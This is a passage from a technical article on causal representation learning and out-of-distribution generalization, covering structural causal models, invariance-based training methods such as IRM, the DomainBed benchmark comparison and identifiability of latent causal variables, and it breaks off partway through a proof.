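# Causal representation learning and out-of-distribution generalization in AI safety research

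## Causal models, interventions and distribution shift

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recover high-level causal variables, and the relations among them, from raw data such as pixels or text. Related research on out-of-distribution generalization studies when a trained system continues to perform well after a distribution shift, which is a change between its training data and the data it processes in use. Many people in both fields conjecture that a system that has captured the causes behind its data should perform better in new circumstances than one that has captured only correlations.

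Much of the agenda that joins the two fields comes from *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, a 2021 review by Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues. They observed that most successes of machine learning relied on "i.i.d." data (independent draws from one fixed distribution), and that practitioners treated interventions and changes of setting as a nuisance to engineer away. They proposed learning from those changes instead.

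AI safety researchers care about behaviour outside training because developers can test a system only in situations they can stage, and nobody can safely stage many of the most dangerous ones. If a system's good conduct depends on some feature of its training that later disappears, more testing under the old conditions will not reveal the problem.

### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that gives the variable's value from its direct causes and random noise:

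$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents"), $U_i$ for the noise, and $f_i$ for the function that combines them. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph, and the usual theory requires that the arrows never form a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that the graph shows which variables depend on which but, unlike the equations, not the form of the dependence. The theory also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. If two of them were dependent, the model would be missing a variable that causes both.

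The standard example is a barometer and a storm. Low atmospheric pressure ($Z$) lowers the barometer's needle ($X$) and causes the storm ($Y$), while the needle and the storm do not affect each other, so the graph is $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressure is low on 20% of days. The needle reads low on 90% of those days and, because the instrument is imperfect, on 10% of the others. Storms occur on 70% of low-pressure days and 5% of the others, which makes 18% of all days. They occur on 50% of days with a low reading, so a low reading helps predict a storm. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand every morning, storms will still occur on 18% of days.

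An intervention is a change imposed on a variable or its mechanism from outside, and the notation $\mathrm{do}(X = x)$ stands for forcing $X$ to the value $x$. The calculation behind the 18% runs as follows. Without interference, the joint distribution factorizes along the graph:

$$P(x, y, z) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

Forcing the needle deletes the factor $P(x \mid z)$, because pressure no longer determines where the needle points, and leaves the other two factors unchanged. The remaining product is $P(z)\,P(y \mid z)$, so the chance of a storm is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.18. Conditioning on a low reading instead selects a subset of days on which low pressure is more common than usual. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the deletion rule, known as the truncated factorization, to define what makes a graph causal, and requires the rule to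 give the right distribution for every intervention on the variables.

To test whether a barometer's reading causes storms, an experimenter has to set the dial independently of the atmospheric pressure, for instance by following a randomizing device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who instead watches the pressure and freely chooses to set the dial in line with it. The dial then still predicts the storm, even though a person set it. A proper intervention also must not affect the outcome except through the variable it sets. A drug trial breaks this condition when the act of giving a pill helps patients through a placebo effect.

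A hard intervention forces a variable to a constant. A soft intervention changes the variable's equation or noise, but the variable still responds to its causes, as when a technician recalibrates the barometer to read slightly low. Most of the changes that cause problems for machine learning systems are soft interventions.

Correlations alone do not reveal this structure. For example, the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and Schölkopf and colleagues point out that all three causal graphs can produce the same observational data. A model can therefore predict very well in its training conditions and still be wrong about the effect of every action. Telling the graphs apart requires further assumptions, or data from interventions or changed conditions. Whether the data and assumptions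 are enough to determine the correct graph is the question of identifiability, which becomes much harder when the variables themselves are unknown.

### Shifts as interventions

Causal models are also useful when distributions differ without anyone intervening. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, altitude ($A$) affects average annual temperature ($T$), and one dataset comes from weather stations in Austria and another from stations in Switzerland. The joint distributions $P(A, T)$ may differ considerably because the two countries have different distributions of altitude. The conditional $P(T \mid A)$ should be nearly the same in both, since it reflects the physics that makes high places cold. An analyst who factors the Austrian joint distribution into $P(A)\,P(T \mid A)$ can therefore reuse $P(T \mid A)$ in Switzerland and re-estimate only $P(A)$. The factorization $P(T)\,P(A \mid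 T)$ describes Austria equally well, but both of its factors will generally be wrong in Switzerland.

Crossing the border acts like a soft intervention on altitude. The general proposal is to treat each environment (a setting with its own data distribution) as the result of an intervention on one or more parts of a single causal model. Richens and Everitt list some shifts that fit this description well: moving an object within an image, adding noise to inputs, or changing the starting conditions of a task in which an agent acts over time.

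With this in hand, out-of-distribution performance gets a definition. Let $g$ be a predictor and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of distributions that a chosen set of interventions can produce. The worst-case risk is

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(g) = \max_{P^{\dagger} \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P^{\dagger}}\big[\mathrm{loss}(Y, g(X))\big]$$

so a predictor is only as good as its result in the worst environment of the set. Somebody has to decide which interventions belong in $\mathcal{P}$, and the learner sees only some of them. The authors concede that the error in the unseen ones can be arbitrarily large. Invariant risk minimization, a method that the next section takes up, is one attempt to get by with a handful of environments.

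Machine learning researchers already had names for particular shifts in the relation between an input $X$ and an output $Y$. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) tied these names to whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, as is natural to expect when the input causes the output. One example is predicting splicing, a step in the processing of genes, from genomic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery is plausibly the same. Even when the mechanism is stable, a learner with finite data may fit a simple function that works where training inputs were common but fails on the new inputs. The usual remedy is to re-weight the training examples so that they resemble the new inputs. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) notes that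 this works only if the two ranges of inputs overlap.

Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. It occurs in problems where the output causes the input, which are common. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image from which a classifier must recover the 7. Label shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$, which the classifier needs for prediction. If a medical test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, a positive result means a 90% chance of illness in a clinic where half the patients are ill, but only about 8% in a population where 1% are ill. Bayes' rule can correct the prediction once the new base rate is known, because the mechanism from illness to test result is unchanged.

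Real inputs often mix causes and effects of the output, as when a doctor has both risk factors and symptoms to go on. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) handles this case by assuming that a change of domain $D$ directly touches only the causes $X_C$, and that the effects $X_E$ depend only on $Y$:

$$P(X_C, Y, X_E \mid D) = P(X_C \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X_C)\,P(X_E \mid Y)$$

Under that assumption both mechanisms carry over to the new domain.

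Sometimes the mechanism itself changes, which researchers often call concept drift. If a school starts teaching its pupils to put a bar through the 7, the link from intended digit to image changes, and correcting for base rates will not help. The learner needs data from the new conditions, or some knowledge of how the mechanism changed.

Selection bias is hard to represent as an intervention. Suppose a hospital admits only people who have at least one of two unrelated diseases. Patients without one disease must have the other, so the two look strongly related in the hospital's data, although neither disease works any differently there. The difference comes from the rule for including cases in the dataset. Causal modellers represent such a rule with an extra variable, "admitted", and condition on it. Richens and Everitt name selection bias as a shift that interventions do not naturally represent.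 They also name changes to the set of variables, such as the arrival of something for which the old model has no variable.

For a fixed set of variables, the opposite worry is that the intervention description is almost too broad. Richens and Everitt observe that mixtures of interventions can produce any distribution over the variables, since one can set all the variables to particular values and randomly vary those values with any chosen frequencies. Calling a shift an intervention is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies how many mechanisms it changes.

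### Independent mechanisms and the hope of transfer

According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, as Schölkopf and colleagues put it in 2021, the process behind the data consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". A mechanism here is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. Changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, so a warmer climate can change the temperature at a given altitude without changing the altitudes themselves. Knowing one mechanism also gives no information about the others, so one cannot learn how fast temperature falls with height from a complete list of Austrian altitudes. The variables themselves can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. Schölkopf and colleagues trace the idea to econometrics, where Trygve Haavelmo assumed in the 1940s that one could change one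 structural equation and leave the rest intact.

From this they drew the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the factors in the causal factorization. This is an empirical assumption about the kinds of change that tend to occur in the world, and the mathematics of causal models does not guarantee it.

If a distribution shift changes only a few causal mechanisms, a model whose parts match the real mechanisms needs to relearn only the affected parts, so it should adapt from fewer examples. A model with some other factorization may have to change every part. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling. Causal knowledge should also protect against some kinds of gaming, because a score that uses only causal features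 is harder to fool. In an example from the 2021 paper, a lender predicts repayment from an applicant's debts and address. Applicants can raise their scores by paying off debt, which probably does make repayment more likely, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably does not.

Early evidence was encouraging but narrow. Schölkopf and colleagues cite experiments in which causal models adapted faster than purely predictive ones after an intervention, but the experimenters had supplied meaningful variables that raw data do not provide. When a finger moves and a cube falls, only a few causal variables change, but many pixels do, and a change of lighting can alter every pixel in the image. Changes are sparse only when described with suitable variables, so the programme needs representation learning as well as causal inference.

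Agents are a further difficulty for the assumption that mechanisms are independent. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit will revise them when supply or demand changes, so its pricing mechanism depends on the mechanisms for supply and demand. Richens and Everitt, citing earlier work on detecting agents in causal models, say that assuming independent mechanisms is equivalent to assuming that the data-generating process contains no agents. The assumption is thus most plausible for physics and least plausible for systems that contain people, firms or capable AI.

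The 2021 paper also considers the objection that one could simply train a huge model on data that cover every intervention. It grants that bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often beat out-of-distribution benchmarks in the short term, but replies that nobody can test beforehand whether the data are diverse enough, and that if they are not, the worst-case error has no bound. That is a good reason to want guarantees, but it does not show that causal methods will outperform scale in practice. The paper also lists obstacles to its own programme, including a lack of consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations and a lack of scalable algorithms even for well-understood cases. By 2024, Richens and Everitt could cite agents that adapt to a wide range of tasks without built-in causal reasoning. They proved, under assumptions that a later section examines, that any agent whose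 performance stays close to optimal across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. The theorem holds however the agent was trained, so it leaves open whether explicit causal methods are the best way to train such an agent. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, still write that causal models are "widely believed" to give stable and transferable predictions, which suggests that the practical question remains unsettled.

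## Learning predictors that hold across environments

If causal mechanisms are independent, the relation between a variable and its direct causes should stay the same when other parts of the system change. A learner with data from several environments can therefore search for the relations that stay fixed and use only those to predict. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers developed several training methods based on this idea. These methods did well on problems designed to require them, but much less well in the broad comparison that followed.

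### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used invariance to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, starts from a target variable $Y$ and candidate predictors $X_1, \dots, X_p$, with measurements from several environments. In its linear form it assumes that some set $S^*$ of the predictors satisfies the same equation in every environment $e$:

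$$Y^e = \mu + \sum_{k \in S^*} \gamma_k X^e_k + \varepsilon^e$$

The intercept $\mu$, the coefficients $\gamma_k$ and the distribution of the noise $\varepsilon^e$ must be the same in every environment $e$, and the noise must be independent of the predictors in $S^*$. The direct causes of $Y$ meet these conditions if the environments differ only by interventions on variables other than $Y$. The analyst does not need to know which variables those interventions changed.

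For every subset of the predictors, the procedure fits a regression and tests, at significance level $\alpha$, whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same across environments. It discards the subsets that fail and reports the variables that belong to all the remaining subsets. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every reported variable is in $S^*$. This holds because a variable outside $S^*$ can be reported only if the test wrongly discards $S^*$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

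Peters and colleagues tried the method on data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, is clearly more variable when experimenters knock out other genes than when they don't, so the empty set of causes fails the test. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so YPL273W alone is a plausible set of causes. However, the method reports it as a cause only if every other set that passes the test also contains it.

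With data from only one environment, the empty set passes the test, so the procedure identifies no causes. Each extra predictor doubles the number of subsets to test. The candidate predictors must also already be sensible causal variables, which pixels are not.

### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to neural networks and raw inputs. Its example is a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to classify the landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is evidence that grass is an unreliable cue. The usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys that evidence.

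A small causal model shows the problem in numbers. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$, and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1 := N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y := X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 := Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here $N(0, v)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $v$, drawn independently each time, and $\sigma^2$ differs between environments. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 for any $\sigma^2$. A regression on both inputs gives weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ to the cause and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ to the effect. In environments with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, the effect gets weights of about 0.91 and 0.95. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data and minimizes the average loss, so the trained model relies almost entirely on $X_2$. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the model's predictions become absurd, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ works as before.

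Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

where $R^e$ is the risk, or expected loss, in environment $e$. The sum rewards accuracy. The constraint requires $w$ to be the best possible classifier on those features in each environment separately. Features whose relation to the label changes would need a different best classifier in each environment, so $\Phi$ has to drop them.

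Solving this directly is hard, because every constraint contains an optimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore trained with a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Now $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in environment $e$. If more confident predictions would reduce the loss in one environment and less confident ones would reduce it in another, the two gradients cannot both be zero. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and invariance, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

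Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear predictor that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is also invariant across all environments the causal model allows. The number of training environments needed grows with the number of inputs. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two environments often sufficed in their experiments.

The spurious correlation must also differ between the training environments. If 85% of cows stood on grass in both countries, the landscape would pass the test, just as the animal's shape does. This limit matters for CoinRun, a video-game experiment in a later section, because the coin is always at the end of the level during training.

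### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0–4 as 0 and the digits 5–9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

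A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in training but 10% of the time in the test, while a rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time throughout. Minimizing training error therefore favours the colour rule.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to two bits, which makes the penalty easy to calculate by hand. Let the label $Y$, the shape $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the loss be half the squared error. The average of $Y X_2$ is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second, while the average of $Y X_1$ is 0.5 in both. For a predictor $cX_2$, the gradients are $c(c - 0.6)$ and $c(c - 0.8)$, which are both zero only when $c = 0$. For a predictor $cX_1$, the gradient is $c(c - 0.5)$ in both environments, so $0.5X_1$ has zero penalty.

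On the real images, averaged over ten runs, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. An ordinary network given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.5% and 73.0%. IRM recovered most of the benefit of removing colour, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. It did require a label showing which environment each image came from.

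### Worst-group training and risk extrapolation

An older response to shifting data is to minimize the loss on whichever part of the data is doing worst. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), solves

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $R_g$ is the risk in group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training got 97.3% of all test images right but only 60.0% in the worst group.

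Changing the objective did not reliably help. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender. A large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is zero in every group, the average and worst-group losses are both at their minimum, so the choice between them no longer affects training. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. With early stopping, training on the worst-group loss raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for ordinary training with early stopping. Average accuracy fell by a few points. The groups were defined by pairing each label with each background or gender, so researchers had to know the misleading feature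 in advance and label it in every training image.

Without such knowledge, worst-group training fails on the coloured digits. When the groups are the two training environments, the colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in one and 10% in the other, while the shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. Worst-group training therefore selects the colour rule, whose worst error rate is lower. If the images were instead grouped by colour and label together, the colour rule would be wrong on every image in the groups where the two disagree, so training would select the shape rule.

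Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, wanted to cover shifts more extreme than any in training. (A later section takes up David Krueger's work in AI safety.) Worst-group training protects against mixtures of the training environments, which means weighted averages with positive weights. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights:

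$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \ \sum_{e} \lambda_e R^e(\theta)$$

On the coloured digits, weights of 8 and −7 reproduce the test environment exactly. The colour rule's error there is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, while the shape rule's error is still 25%. Any rule whose risk differs between training environments looks bad under a large enough extrapolation, so the objective pushes the risks towards equality. A simpler version, which Krueger and colleagues found more stable and effective, penalizes the variance of the risks directly:

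$$\beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(\theta)$$

This version reached 68.7% on the coloured-digit test, about the same as IRM. Worst-case training over the two environments reached 22.3%. Krueger and colleagues marked some results in this comparison as tuned on the test set, a practice that soon became a central issue.

The variance penalty and IRM fail under different conditions. When Krueger and colleagues also changed the mix of digits or shades between environments, the variance penalty did much better than IRM, because it can make a network use more of its capacity for rare inputs. But equal risks are the wrong target when some environments are inherently noisier. A doctor reading blurred scans can be expected to make more mistakes than one reading sharp scans, and forcing equal error rates would only make the second doctor worse. In tests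 with unequal noise, IRM succeeded and risk extrapolation did poorly.

### When the objectives fail

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gave the first formal analysis of classification under IRM. In its model, each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose average for a given label depends on the environment. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments, so any failure would come from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

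If the scrambling is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when $E > d_e$. When $E \le d_e$, some predictors satisfy the constraint, use environmental features and have a lower training loss than the right one. One can construct such a predictor by finding a weighted combination of environmental features whose best coefficient is the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation, and a solution generally exists when there are no more equations than features. The coloured digits have two environments and, in effect, one environmental feature, so they satisfy $E > d_e$. Photographs can contain far more misleading features than there are environments available for training.

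The nonlinear result is more damaging. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the environmental features on inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. It uses them on almost no training inputs, so the penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$. In a sufficiently different environment, the predictor behaves like an ordinary one on nearly every input, and if the misleading correlations reverse there, it is almost always wrong. The same argument applies to risk extrapolation. The theorem does not establish that gradient descent would find such a predictor, but it shows that a near-zero penalty in training is poor evidence of invariance in a distant environment, which is the case the method was designed to handle.

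Kamath and colleagues found a failure in the two-bit task itself. Consider a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, and write $\rho$ for the average of $Y X_1$ and $\kappa_e$ for the average of $Y X_2$ in environment $e$. The gradient in IRM's practical penalty works out as

$$a^2 + b^2 - \rho a + b \kappa_e (2 \rho a - 1)$$

Setting $a = 1/(2\rho)$ removes the only term that depends on the environment. When shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, $\rho$ is 0.8, and $a = 0.625$ with $b \approx 0.33$ makes the gradient zero in every environment even though the predictor uses colour, so adding environments cannot help. In the original task, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the equation has no real solution for $b$. The practical penalty therefore works there but can fail on a version in which shape predicts the label better.

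Kamath and colleagues trained on environments where colour agreed with the label 80% and 75% of the time, and tested where it agreed 10% of the time. The practical form of IRM had a test loss of 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary training. The original principle, which uses an unrestricted classifier instead of the dummy multiplier, had a loss of 0.18. This partly supports the principle, though nobody can train a large network on it directly. Kamath and colleagues also found IRM extremely fragile with only finite samples from each environment.

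### The DomainBed comparison

While theorists studied the objective, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both co-authored the IRM paper, asked in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* whether any of these methods helped in practice. They suspected that published gains often came from inconsistent experimental conditions, particularly in how researchers chose hyperparameters, the settings such as $\lambda$ that are fixed before training. A researcher who chooses them by looking at test results uses information that would not be available in deployment.

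They used their testbed, DomainBed, to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets, including the coloured digits, drawings and photographs of the same objects, and wildlife pictures from different cameras. For each dataset they hid one domain (their word for an environment), trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and chose among them in three ways: by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains, by leaving out one training domain at a time, or by accuracy on the hidden domain, which they called an oracle and did not consider a valid benchmark. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

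| Method | Coloured digits, chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, oracle | Average of seven datasets, chosen on training domains | Average of seven datasets, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Worst-group training | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL (matches feature statistics across domains) | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |

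No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any selection rule. With a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, ordinary training also outperformed the earlier published results on four standard datasets. IRM trailed ordinary training mostly because of DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against 41.2%. Krueger and colleagues later tested their variance penalty on four of the datasets and found that it performed about as well as ordinary training.

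The coloured-digit columns average over all three environments, with each used in turn as the test domain, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% in the IRM paper. IRM's advantage of almost 12 points appears only when the experimenter tunes on the test domain. Held-back data from the training domains contain the same misleading colours, so choosing settings by accuracy on them favours the colour rule. Researchers therefore need a way to set the strength of an invariance penalty without test data, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm without such a method is incomplete.

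They also wrote that their result "does not refute prior work", since some rival methods might improve with the same modern techniques. A more interesting defence is that in all the datasets except the coloured digits, a change of domain alters what the pictures look like but probably not the correct label for a given picture. Krueger and colleagues point out that methods that only promote invariant prediction should not be expected to help with this kind of change, called covariate shift. Arjovsky and colleagues had similarly conceded in 2019 that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relation from picture to label is usually stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of success. They expected invariance to matter more for problems such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the label does not come from the image.

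This is a fair reply, but it narrows the claim considerably. The defenders need natural problems in which the relation between input and label changes across known environments, and in which those environments overlap enough to compare. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and others that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the overlap is substantial. Krueger and colleagues found gains over both IRM and ordinary training in simulated robot control, but they had themselves added the misleading features to the robots' observations.

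### After large-scale pretraining

Most of this debate concerned networks trained on a few modest datasets. Researchers now usually start from a model such as CLIP, which learned to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions, and fine-tune it for the task. A collection of that size probably contains many cows on beaches, so the correlation between cows and grass is weaker even before anyone adds a penalty. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, a 2025 survey of methods that label every pixel in an image, describes a shift in aim from extracting general features from the training domains to preserving those that a pretrained model already has.

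Accuracy on the old benchmarks has risen sharply, but it is a poor measure of out-of-distribution generalization if the pretraining data included the test domains. To separate generalization from the effect of pretraining, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely a CLIP-type model matched images from five DomainBed datasets to their correct labels before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other domains, accuracy was close to perfect on the best-matched images and could be almost zero on the worst-matched ones. This initial match predicted accuracy much better than a test image's similarity to pretraining images did.

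The fine-tuned models sometimes beat a model trained on the test domain when the images were well matched, but every method struggled on the poorly matched images. On those, a recent leading method did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. Pretraining raised the scores mainly by increasing the number of images the model handled well before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on several domains did little to improve its performance on the other images.

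Invariance penalties may even harm pretrained models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that naively forcing such a model to ignore differences between domains can erase useful features it learned from them. The paper's method instead improves CLIP's ability to recognize the domain, so that the model can separate domain information from classification. The paper also reports that existing robust fine-tuning methods lose considerable accuracy on tests designed to be harder for CLIP.

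Researchers still cite the DomainBed result as current five years later. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes well-tuned ordinary training as hard to beat. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) adds that many specialized methods show no consistent advantage under fair model selection, while combining several models often brings substantial gains. The IRM objective also remains in use. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) applies it to the editing of models that process both text and images, where the experimenter can construct the environments instead of finding them.

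## Recovering causal variables from raw data

Invariant causal prediction picks causes from a list of candidate variables, but raw data such as a photograph or a sentence comes with no such list. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables from the data itself. Most of the early papers studied whether a learner with unlimited data could find the right variables at all.

In the standard set-up, hidden variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$ follow a structural causal model, and an unknown mixing function $g$ turns them into the observation:

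$$x = g(z)$$

For a photograph, $z$ might hold the position of a lamp, the position of a cube and the length of the cube's shadow, while $g$ represents the optics of the scene and the camera. The learner receives many samples of $x$, but not $z$, $g$ or the causal graph. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) make the usual assumption that $g$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so two different scenes never give the same picture. This requires $x$ to have at least as many dimensions as $z$.

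The learner trains an encoder that maps $x$ to an estimate $\hat{z}$. The best it can hope for is

$$\hat{z}_{\pi(i)} = s_i(z_i)$$

where $\pi$ reorders the variables and each $s_i$ is an invertible function of one variable. No data could settle which variable to list first, or whether to measure a shadow in centimetres or inches. Moran and Aragam separate this recovery of the variables from recovery of the arrows between them, which, as in the stork example, the joint distribution alone does not determine.

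### The rotation problem

Suppose that pictures of a disc vary in two ways, brightness $z_1$ and size $z_2$, and that both are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

$$\tilde{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \tilde{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves it unchanged. The new variables are therefore also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A mixing function that first undoes the rotation and then applies $g$ produces the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures can distinguish brightness and size from the two blends. But the two descriptions differ in what an intervention does, because forcing $\tilde{z}_1$ to a new value while holding $\tilde{z}_2$ fixed changes both the brightness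 and the size of the disc.

If $g$ is linear, independent variables can be recovered when they are non-Gaussian. For example, two independent variables spread evenly over a square become dependent after a 45-degree rotation, because the square becomes a diamond, and near its corners the value of one coordinate limits the range of the other. Requiring the learned variables to be independent therefore rules out this rotation. Statisticians have long used this fact in independent component analysis, which recovers the variables up to order and scale.

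When $g$ is nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the variables. One can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate them together, and stretch them back, and the resulting mixtures are still independent and have the original distributions. Causal variables usually depend on one another, which allows even more alternatives that fit the data. A generative model can therefore produce perfect images while its internal variables are arbitrary mixtures of the real ones. Moran and Aragam suggest that this is one reason generation has advanced much faster than understanding.

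### What restores identifiability

Data from a second environment can distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones. If the variance of brightness is 4 there and the variance of size is still 1, the rotated variables have a covariance of $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$. A learner that assumes the variables are independent in both environments can therefore reject this rotation.

Paired observations can also be used to recover hidden variables. Two photographs of the same object under different lighting share some hidden values exactly, so the learner can look for features that agree across each pair. In a video, time order helps if each variable's next value depends on only a few current ones, because mixing the variables together would create more dependencies. The mixing function can also be sparse. For example, some genes may respond to only one biological process, and these "anchor features"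 identify the hidden variable behind them.

Interventions are the most informative source, and biologists can now perform them in bulk by editing one gene at a time and measuring the activity of all the others. Moran and Aragam cite a proof by Squires and others that recovering the causal graph in general requires at least one intervention on each hidden variable, even with linear mixing.

Buchholz and others proved a representative theorem in 2023, which Moran and Aragam present with these assumptions:

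1. The observation is $x = g(z)$, where $g$ is differentiable and never maps two values of $z$ to the same $x$.
2. The hidden variables are Gaussian and follow a linear structural causal model without loops, $z = Az + \nu$, with independent noise terms $\nu$.
3. The learner has the distribution of $x$ without interventions and, for each hidden variable, its distribution under a perfect intervention on that variable alone. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from all its causes, but may leave it random.

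Under these assumptions, the distributions of $x$ determine the hidden variables up to their order and scale, and also determine the causal graph.

The proof starts from variables that have no causes. Let $z_1 := \nu_1$ and $z_2 := \beta z_1 + \nu_2$, with noise of variance 1. The inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix, is

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + \beta^2 & -\beta \\ -\beta & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

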